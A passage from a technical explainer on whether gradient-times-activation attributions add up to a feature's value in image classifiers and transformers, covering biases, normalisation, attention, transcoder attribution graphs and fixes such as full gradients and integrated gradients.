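So a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a gap that varies a third as much as the logit does.

A high correlation guarantees that we can predict $f$ from $E$ after fitting a slope and an intercept. The remaining errors have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times that of $f$, which is 31% at $r = 0.95$ and 14% at $r = 0.99$. A high correlation is therefore enough for roughly ranking images, but not for treating excitation and inhibition as amounts that cancel to leave the feature's value. For example, if $f$ is always 5 more than $E$, an image with equal excitation and inhibition has a logit of 5 instead of 0.

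The appendix adds two measures, Spearman correlation and L1 distance. Spearman correlation compares only the ranks of the values, so, like Pearson correlation, it does not detect constant gaps or wrong scales. It also misses any curved relationship that preserves the order. For the three layers above, it gives 1, 1 and 0.8, the same as Pearson correlation. L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between $E$ and $f$, so it detects all three kinds of error. But it is in the units of the logit, so an average error of 1 is serious if the logit varies by 2 and minor if it varies by 20. The slope and intercept of the best-fitting line at each layer would show directly whether $E$ has the wrong scale or a constant gap.

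Correlation also depends on how varied the images are. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the logit, the correlation is 0.98 across images whose logits have a standard deviation of 5. It is 0.71 across more similar images whose logits have a standard deviation of 1. The validation set is very diverse, so the match among similar images may be worse than the overall correlation suggests, unless the gap also varies less among them.

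The test used logits, but Hamblin and colleagues go on to study hidden features, such as the curve detector in InceptionV1. The bias formula applies to both. Before its ReLU, a hidden unit is a weighted sum of the layer directly below plus a constant, so the correlation at that layer is again exactly 1. A hidden feature also has fewer layers of biases between it and a given earlier layer than a logit does. We might therefore expect hidden features to match at least as well as logits, but the experiment didn't test this, and fewer biases don't always mean a smaller gap.

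### Why the sum fails for probabilities

Hamblin and colleagues avoided one known failure by using logits as targets instead of probabilities. With two classes and the second logit at 0, softmax reduces to the sigmoid discussed earlier. When the first logit is 5, the sigmoid's slope is only 0.0066, so the attributions add up to about 3% of the probability.

For any number of classes, differentiating the softmax gives the sum of the attributions to the logits:

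$$E = p_c \Bigl( z_c - \sum_j p_j z_j \Bigr),$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the class we are explaining and $p_c$ its probability. The term in brackets is the difference between this logit and the average logit, weighted by probability. As the classifier becomes certain of the class, the average approaches $z_c$ and the sum approaches zero. In the two-class example, the sum first rises and then falls:

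| First logit | Probability | Attribution sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

If we ranked images by $E$, the most confident predictions would be near the bottom. Attributing to an earlier layer doesn't fix this, because even if the attributions for each logit add up exactly, they still pass through the same nearly flat softmax.

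Both the mathematics and measurements support this explanation. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took thirty random ImageNet images and dimmed each one by multiplying its pixel intensities by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They ran the dimmed images through GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and tracked the probability of the highest-scoring class. As $\alpha$ increased, the probability levelled off for every image, and for most images it did so at around $\alpha = 0.2$.

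These curves tell us about the attribution sum because, by the chain rule, their slope at full brightness is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha x) \Big|_{\alpha = 1} = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = E ,$$

where $F$ is the probability and $x$ the original image. If a curve is high but flat at $\alpha = 1$, the probability is high but the pixel attributions add up to almost nothing.

### Why batch normalisation makes the match worse

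Batch normalisation takes a weighted sum $z$, subtracts an average $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of images. A trained network normally uses fixed running averages instead, so the layer multiplies its input by a constant and adds another constant.

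Suppose $z = 10$, $\mu = 8$, $\sigma = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The output is 1, but the slope is 1/2, so slope times input is 5. The difference of −4 comes from the constant $-\mu/\sigma$, which acts as a bias even though the network doesn't store it as one. Srinivas and Fleuret count such constants among the implicit biases and observe that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit biases.

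A large constant wouldn't lower the correlation if it always contributed the same amount to the logit. But its contribution depends on the gradient, which changes from image to image as ReLUs switch on and off. Suppose a ReLU follows the layer above, and the feature is three times the ReLU's output. For five images with different values of $z$, we get:

| $z$ | Normalised value | Feature's value | Attribution sum | Gap |
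|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 | −12 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 15 | −12 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 18 | −12 |

The attribution sum jumps by 12 when the ReLU switches on, and the correlation across these images is 0.87. If the implicit bias were −0.1 instead of −4, the jump would be 0.3. A logit depends on many thousands of such units, whose jumps may add up or partly cancel.

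The size of the bias matters more than the presence of a normalisation layer. After training, engineers often merge batch normalisation into the preceding layer by multiplying the weights by $\gamma/\sigma$ and adding $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$ as an ordinary bias. The merged network computes the same function and has the same gradients at every ReLU layer, so the gaps are the same. A network trained without batch normalisation would therefore match just as poorly if its biases were equally large.

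The drop in models with batch normalisation has been measured, and the arithmetic shows how implicit biases could cause it, but it is still a conjecture that they are the main cause. We could test this by computing each layer's bias contributions and measuring how much they vary across images. Grabska-Barwińska's result for ResNet-50 fits the conjecture, since the model uses batch normalisation and its poor attribution sums became exact when it was retrained without biases.

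The sum can also fail to match if the network is left in training mode, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the activations themselves. Doubling every $z$ in the batch then doubles both $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the normalised values stay the same. By the same argument as for Euler's theorem, the attributions to $z$ add up to zero over the batch, whatever the feature's value.

### Why the sum collapses at the pixels

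Hamblin and colleagues used logits, so softmax can't explain the collapse at the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues also found that the logit of the top class levels off as an image brightens. The slope of this curve at full brightness is again the pixel attribution sum, so a flat curve means the sum is much smaller than the logit. In a ReLU network, the difference would come from the biases.

They also saw activations in intermediate layers level off, changing less and less as the image brightened. Any feature in those layers must then change little, so pixel attributions should also fall short for hidden features. Attributions from one hidden layer to another depend instead on how the feature responds when we scale the earlier layer's own activations, so this result isn't evidence against them.

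Sundararajan and colleagues conjecture that the gradients of important features flatten during training, but only once the network has learned those features well and the input is far from the decision boundary.

There are three common explanations for why pixel attributions fail to add up to the logit: more biases lie between the pixels and the logit, the zero point of a pixel is arbitrary, and gradients become noisy over many layers. In a network made only of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, all three act through the biases.

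Since the gap at any layer comes only from the biases of later layers, the attribution sums at neighbouring layers differ by the contributions of one layer's biases:

$$E_l = E_{l+1} - \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{layer } l+1} b_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m} .$$

Moving from the first ReLU layer to the pixels therefore changes the sum only by the contributions of the first layer's biases, so in a network of this kind any sudden collapse in the correlation at that step must come from them. As a hypothetical example, suppose the gap is unrelated to the logit and the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.32. The first layer's bias contributions would have to vary enough to increase the spread of the gap from a third of the logit's spread to three times it.

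The arbitrary choice of zero point also affects the first-layer biases. Most image classifiers receive normalised intensities instead of raw ones. A common recipe scales red values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229. Zero then represents a medium red intensity, and a red intensity of 0 becomes −2.12. A pixel with a red intensity of 0.6 becomes 0.502. If the logit's gradient with respect to this normalised value is 2, the attribution is 1.0. With respect to the raw intensity, the gradient is $2/0.229 = 8.7$ and the attribution is 5.2, although the network and the image are the same.

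We can merge this step into the first layer, just as we merged batch normalisation. A first-layer weight $w$ on a red pixel then adds $-2.12\,w$ to the bias. Choosing a different zero point is the same as choosing different first-layer biases, so it changes the pixel sum but not the sums at later layers. The zero point is less ambiguous after a ReLU, where zero means the unit is off.

Ancona and colleagues ran a related test called sensitivity-$n$. They set random sets of $n$ pixels to zero and compared the sum of those pixels' attributions with the change in the output. For each image and each $n$, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two quantities across 100 sets, then averaged it over a thousand images. Hamblin and colleagues also used the Pearson correlation, but calculated it across whole images instead of across parts of one image.

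On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output. Their attribution maps also varied sharply between neighbouring pixels. A shallow text classifier that behaved almost linearly gave nearly perfect correlations for almost every $n$. The two models differ in much more than depth, so the comparison doesn't show that depth causes the noise. In *Soft Local Completeness*, Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct overall sum isn't enough for faithful attributions, and they also encourage completeness within regions of the attribution map.

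Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of misleading gradients. GoogLeNet identified a photograph of a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, but most pixels with large gradients were to the left of or above the camera. When they blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly to 0.9966.

In a ReLU network without biases, the attributions add up exactly, however noisy the gradients are. Noisy gradients cause a mismatch only because they also multiply the biases. As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, a convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position in the image. The total contribution of that bias is its value times the sum of the gradients at all those positions, and this sum can vary a lot between images.

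This may also explain why the match weakens in the early layers. For a standard 224-by-224 image, ResNet-50's first layer has $112 \times 112 = 12{,}544$ positions, and its last convolutional layer has $7 \times 7 = 49$. If the gradients at different positions varied independently, the spread of their sum would grow with the square root of the number of positions, so it would be 112 times the spread of a single gradient in the first layer and 7 times in the last. This explanation is a conjecture, because neighbouring gradients aren't independent and their typical size also changes from layer to layer.

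## Does the sum match in transformers?

In transformers, attributions computed as activation times gradient usually don't add up to the feature's value. These networks divide activations by their own size and multiply activations together, and both operations prevent a match even without biases. The usual remedy is to hold certain quantities constant while computing the gradient. This makes the sum close or equal to the feature's value, but the attribution then leaves out how those quantities were computed.

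### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. For each token it keeps a vector of activations called the residual stream. Each block takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several heads, and each head outputs a weighted average of linearly transformed activations from the tokens it reads. The head scores each of these tokens by comparing the token's key vector with the receiving token's query vector, and a softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. MLP blocks then process each token separately. In many newer models, MLP blocks are gated, meaning they multiply two transformed copies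 of their input.

Most transformers also normalise the stream before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. In both cases the divisor changes with every input, whereas a trained batch normalisation layer divides by a fixed number.

### Normalisation cancels the sum

Take a layer with two activations, $h = (3, 4)$, and let the feature be the first activation divided by the length of the vector:

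$$f = \frac{h_1}{\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6 .$$

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Attribution with the length held at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.128 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.096 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 0.6 |

The attributions sum to zero, as they do for batch normalisation in training mode, because doubling both activations leaves $f$ at 0.6. If we hold the length fixed at 5, the feature is $h_1/5$, and the attributions sum to 0.6, as they should.

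Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm. The attributions below the layer add up to those above it times

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[h]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[h]} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the total gets through.

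The residual stream carries activations around each block as well as through it, so the sum at earlier layers is usually not zero, but it isn't the feature's value either. Suppose the final residual stream is the vector (3, 4), which is an earlier stream (1, 4) plus a block's output (2, 0). With the gradients in the table, the block's output gets an attribution of $2 \times 0.128 = 0.256$. The earlier stream directly gets $0.128 - 0.384 = -0.256$, and its attributions through the block add up to zero because the block normalises its input. So $E$ at the earlier layer is −0.256, although the feature's value is 0.6.

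The same reasoning works for any number of blocks. If each block normalises its input and the model normalises the final stream, $E$ at any layer is minus the total attribution of the outputs that later blocks add. The sum can then be most negative when later blocks raise the logit most. This might explain why the attribution sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs in a transformer that classified handwritten digits, a result that surprised Ali and colleagues.

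### Products count double

Multiplication causes the opposite error. If $f = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the gradients are 3 and 2, so each factor gets an attribution of 6. The attributions add up to 12, twice the value, because each factor gets credit for the whole product.

A gated MLP multiplies two functions of the same activations. If the gate is a ReLU and there are no biases, the attributions sum to exactly twice the feature's value when the gate is on. Many models instead use a smooth gate such as SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$. With SiLU, the sum is 2.27 times the value at $z = 1$ but only 0.24 times the value at $z = -2$, so no single correction factor works.

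Attention also multiplies its weights by the vectors they average, and both depend on the activations. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with activations 2 and 0, and each token's score is its activation times the query token's activation, which is 1, times a learned constant of 0.549. The scores are then 1.10 and 0, and a softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The head's output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5.

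| Token | Attribution | Attribution with the weights held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First token read | 1.91 | 1.5 |
| Second token read | 0 | 0 |
| Query token | 0.41 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.32 | 1.5 |

Raising the first token's activation increases the number that the head averages and draws more attention to that token. The gradient includes both effects, so the sum exceeds the output. Ali and colleagues trace the excess to the covariance between the scores and the activations under the attention weights. In this example the covariance is 0.41, and the excess is twice that. If the head attended most to tokens that lower the feature, the covariance would be negative and the sum would fall short.

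### Freezing the weights and denominators

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalisation denominators as constants. In code, they detach these terms so that no gradient flows through them in the backward pass. The rest of the calculation is ordinary activation times gradient and takes no longer than before.

Once we freeze these quantities, attention is a weighted sum with fixed weights and normalisation is multiplication by a fixed number. If the MLPs use ReLUs and no gates, the only remaining gap comes from the biases, including the learned shifts in LayerNorm, as in a convolutional ReLU network.

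They tested this by comparing the attribution sum with the output for two trained transformers, the digit classifier and a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. With both quantities frozen, the sums followed the outputs much more closely than before. Small mismatches remained, which they think probably come from biases.

They also measured which of the two changes helped more. For the film reviews, they started with a blank text, added the words back in order of attribution, and tracked the probability of the correct class. That probability averaged 0.847 with plain gradients, 0.855 with frozen attention weights, 0.907 with frozen denominators and 0.908 with both, so nearly all of the improvement came from freezing the normalisation denominators.

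Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use the remaining gap between the summed attributions and the logit to check for programming errors. With all biases set to zero, the two should be exactly equal, so any mismatch points to a mistake in the code.

The activation functions inside the MLPs need a rule too, because a GELU or SiLU has an implicit bias. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) passes the whole attribution of an activation function's output to its only input. This amounts to replacing the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, so multiplying by the input gives exactly the function's value.

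### Sending credit through the attention weights

Freezing the attention weights gives no credit to the queries and keys that determine where a head attends, so Achtibat and colleagues keep the weights in the calculation. They avoid double counting by splitting each product equally between its factors, so a product of 6 gives 3 to each. The attention weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys.

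Some of the total disappears in the softmax. With $N$ tokens, scores of zero still produce weights of $1/N$, so part of the output doesn't come from the scores. Achtibat and colleagues treat this part as a hidden bias, which keeps its share of the attribution. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in image transformers. The attributions added up to 0.29 of the logit with the softmax rule, and to 0.82 when they froze the attention weights.

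The rule whose attributions add up to a smaller share of the logit can still be better at finding the tokens that matter. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of attribution and scored each method by how much more the prediction worsened when the most relevant tokens were removed first. For next-word prediction in LLaMA 2-7b, their rule scored 10.93, frozen attention 7.85 and plain gradients 0.18. In a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7b, the top-ranked token was part of the correct answer 96% of the time with their rule and 50% with frozen attention. For an image transformer, their rule and frozen attention scored almost the same, at 6.19 and 6.06.

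Nishankar and colleagues also tested five image models whose attention or downsampling differs from that of a standard transformer. They first applied AttnLRP without adding rules for the new operations, then their own method, which freezes attention weights and denominators throughout. The table gives the sum of the pixel attributions as a share of the logit, over 100 images.

| Model | AttnLRP without added rules | HiLRP |
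|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The attributions in these full-size models sum to zero because they cancel, as in the two-unit example. One normalisation layer that the software fails to freeze is enough to cause this, and the program gives no error message. The maps can also look convincing. In the four models with a sum of zero, the highest-scoring pixel was inside the object in 80% to 93% of images. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a check that stops the program if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

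Even their own sums are far below 1 at the pixels. They attribute this to a rule they use on convolutional layers and on the step that turns pixels into tokens. The rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which makes the map less noisy but changes the total. Between token layers, their reference implementation preserves the total up to rounding error. As in convolutional classifiers, the sum is therefore least likely to be correct at the pixels, but for a different reason.

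Current software makes layer-by-layer attribution easy. LXT, the library that implements AttnLRP, has a guide called *Latent Feature Attribution*, whose example code multiplies activations by modified gradients at every layer of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B. This product is the attribution vector $S$ computed with a different backward pass. But the code then divides each layer's attributions by the largest one, so the plot can't show whether the sum matches the logit.

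### Sparse autoencoder and transcoder features

Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually use a small network called a sparse autoencoder to look for features. Its encoder computes the features from a layer's activations, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the few active features. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

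Before its activation function, such a feature has the value

$$f = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b ,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that the encoder reads, $\mathbf{w}$ the feature's encoder weights and $b$ its bias. If $\mathbf{x}$ consists of the outputs of attention heads, placed end to end or added together, the dot product splits into one term per head. The terms add up to $f - b$ exactly, and we don't need to freeze anything, because the head outputs already contain the results of the softmax. Freezing becomes necessary when we go back through the heads to the activations they read, or if a normalisation layer comes between the heads and the encoder.

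The activation function rarely stops the attributions from adding up to the feature's value. A ReLU passes an active feature's value through unchanged. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) instead uses a Top-k rule, which keeps the 1,024 largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A selected feature also keeps its value, so its activation is linear in the encoder's input. The linear formula doesn't show why the feature was selected, which depends on the other values in the layer.

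Transcoders extend this linearity across MLPs. An ordinary path from one layer's features to another's runs through the MLP's activation functions, but a transcoder replaces them with features that write directly to the residual stream. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token as

$$a_s \, (\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{w}_t) ,$$

where $a_s$ is the earlier feature's activation, $\mathbf{d}_s$ its decoder vector and $\mathbf{w}_t$ the later feature's encoder weights. Only $a_s$ depends on the input, apart from the frozen normalisation factor. The dot product is the same for every input, so we can calculate it once from the weights.

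### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) combine these pieces into a graph of how a language model produces a particular output. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they replace the model's MLPs with these features and fix the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. They also add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. The resulting model therefore reproduces the original activations and logits exactly.

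The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s} ,$$

where $h_t$ is the target's value before its activation function and the gradient treats all the frozen quantities as constants. This is again activation times gradient, so the incoming edges of a feature are its attribution vector, with sources from many layers instead of one. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, one backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges at once.

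Here is a made-up example for one feature:

| Source | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature A | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Earlier feature B | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Token embedding | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Error term | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoder bias | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Feature's value | | | 2.1 |

Error terms behave like biases, since they feed into other nodes but have no incoming edges. The encoder of Ameisen and colleagues has no bias, so the edges alone add up to the feature's value. Other transcoders have an encoder bias, as in *Metonymic Circuits*, and we have to count it as a separate source. Without the last two sources in the table, the sum would be 2.0, which is nearly correct only because the error and the bias almost cancel.

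Later work uses the same method in other settings. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes both images and text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies how a model differs from the one it came from, so its features represent only that difference and the original MLPs stay in place. Paths between features therefore pass through the MLPs' activation functions, and the paper uses relevance propagation to carry attributions through them.

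### How much of the sum comes from errors

The edges into a feature add up even if the transcoder is poor, because the error terms account for whatever it misses. A correct sum therefore isn't evidence of a good graph. The graph's quality depends on how much of the sum comes from features we can interpret.

One measure is the transcoder's normalised error in reconstructing the MLP outputs. In the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, this error was about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they removed the error terms and stopped freezing attention and normalisation, the transcoder version of the small model had the same most likely next token as the original for only half of the test prompts.

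They also give each graph a completeness score. This is the share of a node's incoming edge weight that comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. Edges count by absolute size, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. For the feature in the table, the share is $4.0/4.5 = 0.89$, leaving out the bias, even though its attribution is exact in the earlier sense of completeness.

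The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only paths to the output that start at the embeddings, not at error terms. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ much more because errors can enter at every step of a path. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If 80% of the input at each step comes from non-error sources, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps. If the share is 78%, about 40% remains after 3.7 steps. These rough estimates are close to the measured replacement scores.

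*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reported higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Completeness was about 0.95 and replacement about 0.8, while the transcoders explained 70–80% of the variance in the activations they reconstructed. These models are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the prompts differ, so the scores don't show how much the method has improved. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured both scores on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and found that both rise with conversation length. It offers several hypotheses for this but doesn't test them, including that embeddings account for less of the total influence in longer texts.

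Averages can also hide prompts where the graph is nearly useless. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The edges into the features behind the model's refusal still added up to those features' values, but nobody could trace the features back to the prompt.

### What freezing leaves out

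A frozen attribution is exact for a linearised model on one input, but it can give badly wrong predictions when the activations change. In the two-unit example, freezing the length gives $f = h_1/5$, so doubling $h_1$ to 6 should raise the feature to 1.2. In the real network, the length also grows, so the feature only reaches 0.83.

Frozen attributions also miss inhibition that works by enlarging a denominator or diverting attention. The second unit gets a frozen attribution of zero, yet removing it would shrink the denominator and raise the feature from 0.6 to 1. Plain gradients capture this effect, as the −0.384 in the table. In the attention example, the second token has an activation of 0 and gets no attribution, but it receives a quarter of the head's attention. Without it, the head would output 2 instead of 1.5.

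Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely their rewritten model matches the original by making the same changes in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the frozen denominators caused the errors in size. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. So the graphs are useful for finding important connections but much less reliable for predicting exact effects.

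Sometimes we want to explain the part that was frozen. Ameisen and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with another "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly shows edges running directly from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, this happens because "Aunt" came before it. They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

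### Attributing the attention weights

To explain where a head attends, we can attribute its scores. A score is the product of a query and a key, so separate attributions to the two sides would count it twice. But we can attribute it to pairs. If the query token's stream is a sum of feature vectors $a_i \mathbf{d}_i$ and the key token's is a sum of $a'_j \mathbf{d}'_j$, the score is

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, a'_j \; \mathbf{d}_i^{\top} M \, \mathbf{d}'_j ,$$

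where the matrix $M$ combines the head's query and key weights and the frozen normalisation factors. Each product appears once, so the pairs add up to the score exactly, provided that we also include error terms and biases. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, we might expect a large term for a feature meaning "this word is Aunt" paired with one meaning "the word before this was Aunt".

After the softmax, this decomposition is still exact for the logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' attention weights, though not for the weights themselves. This logarithm equals the difference between the tokens' scores. In the earlier example, the weights 0.75 and 0.25 have a ratio of 3, and the scores differ by $\ln 3 = 1.10$.

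Ameisen and colleagues point out that the number of feature pairs grows quadratically with the number of active features. With about a hundred active features per token, each attention score in each head involves about 10,000 pairs. Looking at one head at a time can also mislead if several heads contribute to the same effect.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. Other researchers reduce the number of terms by looking for a few directions that matter. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of a model write into tokens, causing a head to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive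 Covariances* splits the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components. In large language models, these include components for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together. A head gives a token a high score when the query and key align within these components.

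## Can the sum be made exact?

We can make the sum exact by counting the biases as contributors, training the network without them, averaging the gradient along a path, or replacing the gradient with rules that keep the total the same from layer to layer. Each method has a drawback, and the methods differ in how much they attribute to each unit. The small ReLU network from earlier shows these differences. At $h = (2, 1, 1)$ its value is 4.2, but the entries of $S = (4, 2.5, -5)$ add up to 1.5, which leaves a gap of 2.7.

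### Counting the biases as contributors

The fix that takes the least computation is to list the biases alongside the units. Srinivas and Fleuret use the term "full gradients" for the gradients for the units together with the contributions of the biases. In the example, the biases supply the missing 2.7. The backward pass that produces $S$ already computes the gradient at every weighted sum, so including the biases adds little computation.

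The drawback is that 64% of the value now isn't attributed to any unit in the layer we chose. That part also varies with the input, because the input decides which ReLUs are on and therefore which biases count. The bias on the third hidden unit adds 1.5 only because the second and third input units switched that hidden unit on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that kept only the bias part of a classifier's output. The classifier still got more than 30% of test images right on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so the bias contributions carry a lot of information about the image.

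Srinivas and Fleuret also show the bias contributions in a picture, which they call FullGrad. The bias contributions of each convolutional filter form a small map. Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute values of these maps, rescale them, enlarge them to the size of the input image and add them up. When they blacked out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest, the output of a VGG-16 classifier changed less than with integrated gradients or the other methods they tried.

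But the picture is no longer exact, because absolute values discard the signs and, as Wang and colleagues point out, FullGrad also drops the biases of fully connected layers. Signs matter for some tasks. A version without absolute values worked better when Srinivas and Fleuret chose which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3.

### Training without biases

If the network has no biases, $S$ is already exact. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* measured how much accuracy is lost without biases by training three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients, both computed at the pixels.

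| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The paper calls the loss of accuracy marginal. That is fair for VGG16, but the ResNet-50 variant's error rate rose from 7.44% to 8.88%, an increase of about a fifth. The sum wouldn't be exact for an ordinary ResNet-50, because its batch normalisation has implicit biases.

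The two methods agree in the last column because multiplying all activations in a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number leaves the gradient unchanged. Averaging the gradient between zero and $h$ therefore gives the gradient at $h$. The paper proves more generally that if scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^k$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by $k$. Dividing by $k$ also corrects the double counting in a bias-free gated MLP with a ReLU gate, where $k = 2$.

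Bias-free networks have the useful side effect that dimming an image doesn't change the predicted class. They are also restricted to an output of zero when the input is all zeros. The paper advises checking first whether a given model can do without its biases.

The bigger problem for interpretability is that this method explains a different network. For example, a retrained InceptionV1 may not contain the curve detector we wanted to understand in the original.

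### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients leaves the network alone. Take a baseline $h'$ in the earlier layer, move in a straight line from $h'$ to the actual activations $h$, and average the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (h_i - h'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\bigl(h' + t(h - h')\bigr)\, dt .$$

The proof of completeness takes one line. Let $\phi(t)$ be the feature's value at position $t$ on the path. By the chain rule its slope is $\sum_i (h_i - h'_i)\, \partial f/\partial h_i$, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus the integral of the slope is the total change:

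$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \phi'(t)\, dt = \phi(1) - \phi(0) = f(h) - f(h') .$$

Nothing here depends on the activation function. Kinks do no harm, because we can apply the theorem to each straight piece between them.

In the small network with a zero baseline, the path runs through $(2t, t, t)$. Along it, the first hidden unit stays on, the second stays off, and the third switches on at $t = 1/3$, where the gradient changes from $(2, 4, -2)$ to $(2, 2.5, -5)$. The weighted average gradient is $(2, 3, -4)$, so the attributions are $(4, 3, -4)$. They add up to 3, which is the feature's value, 4.2, minus its value at the baseline, $f(0) = 1.2$.

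Compared with $S$, the second unit's attribution is 0.5 higher and the third's is 1 higher. These increases add up to the 1.5 that full gradients assigned to the bias on the third hidden unit. Integrated gradients divides this amount between the two units that switched the hidden unit on, in proportion to what they feed into it. The remaining 1.2 comes from biases that were already active at the baseline, and no unit receives it. The attributions therefore sum exactly to the feature's change from the baseline but fall short of its full value.

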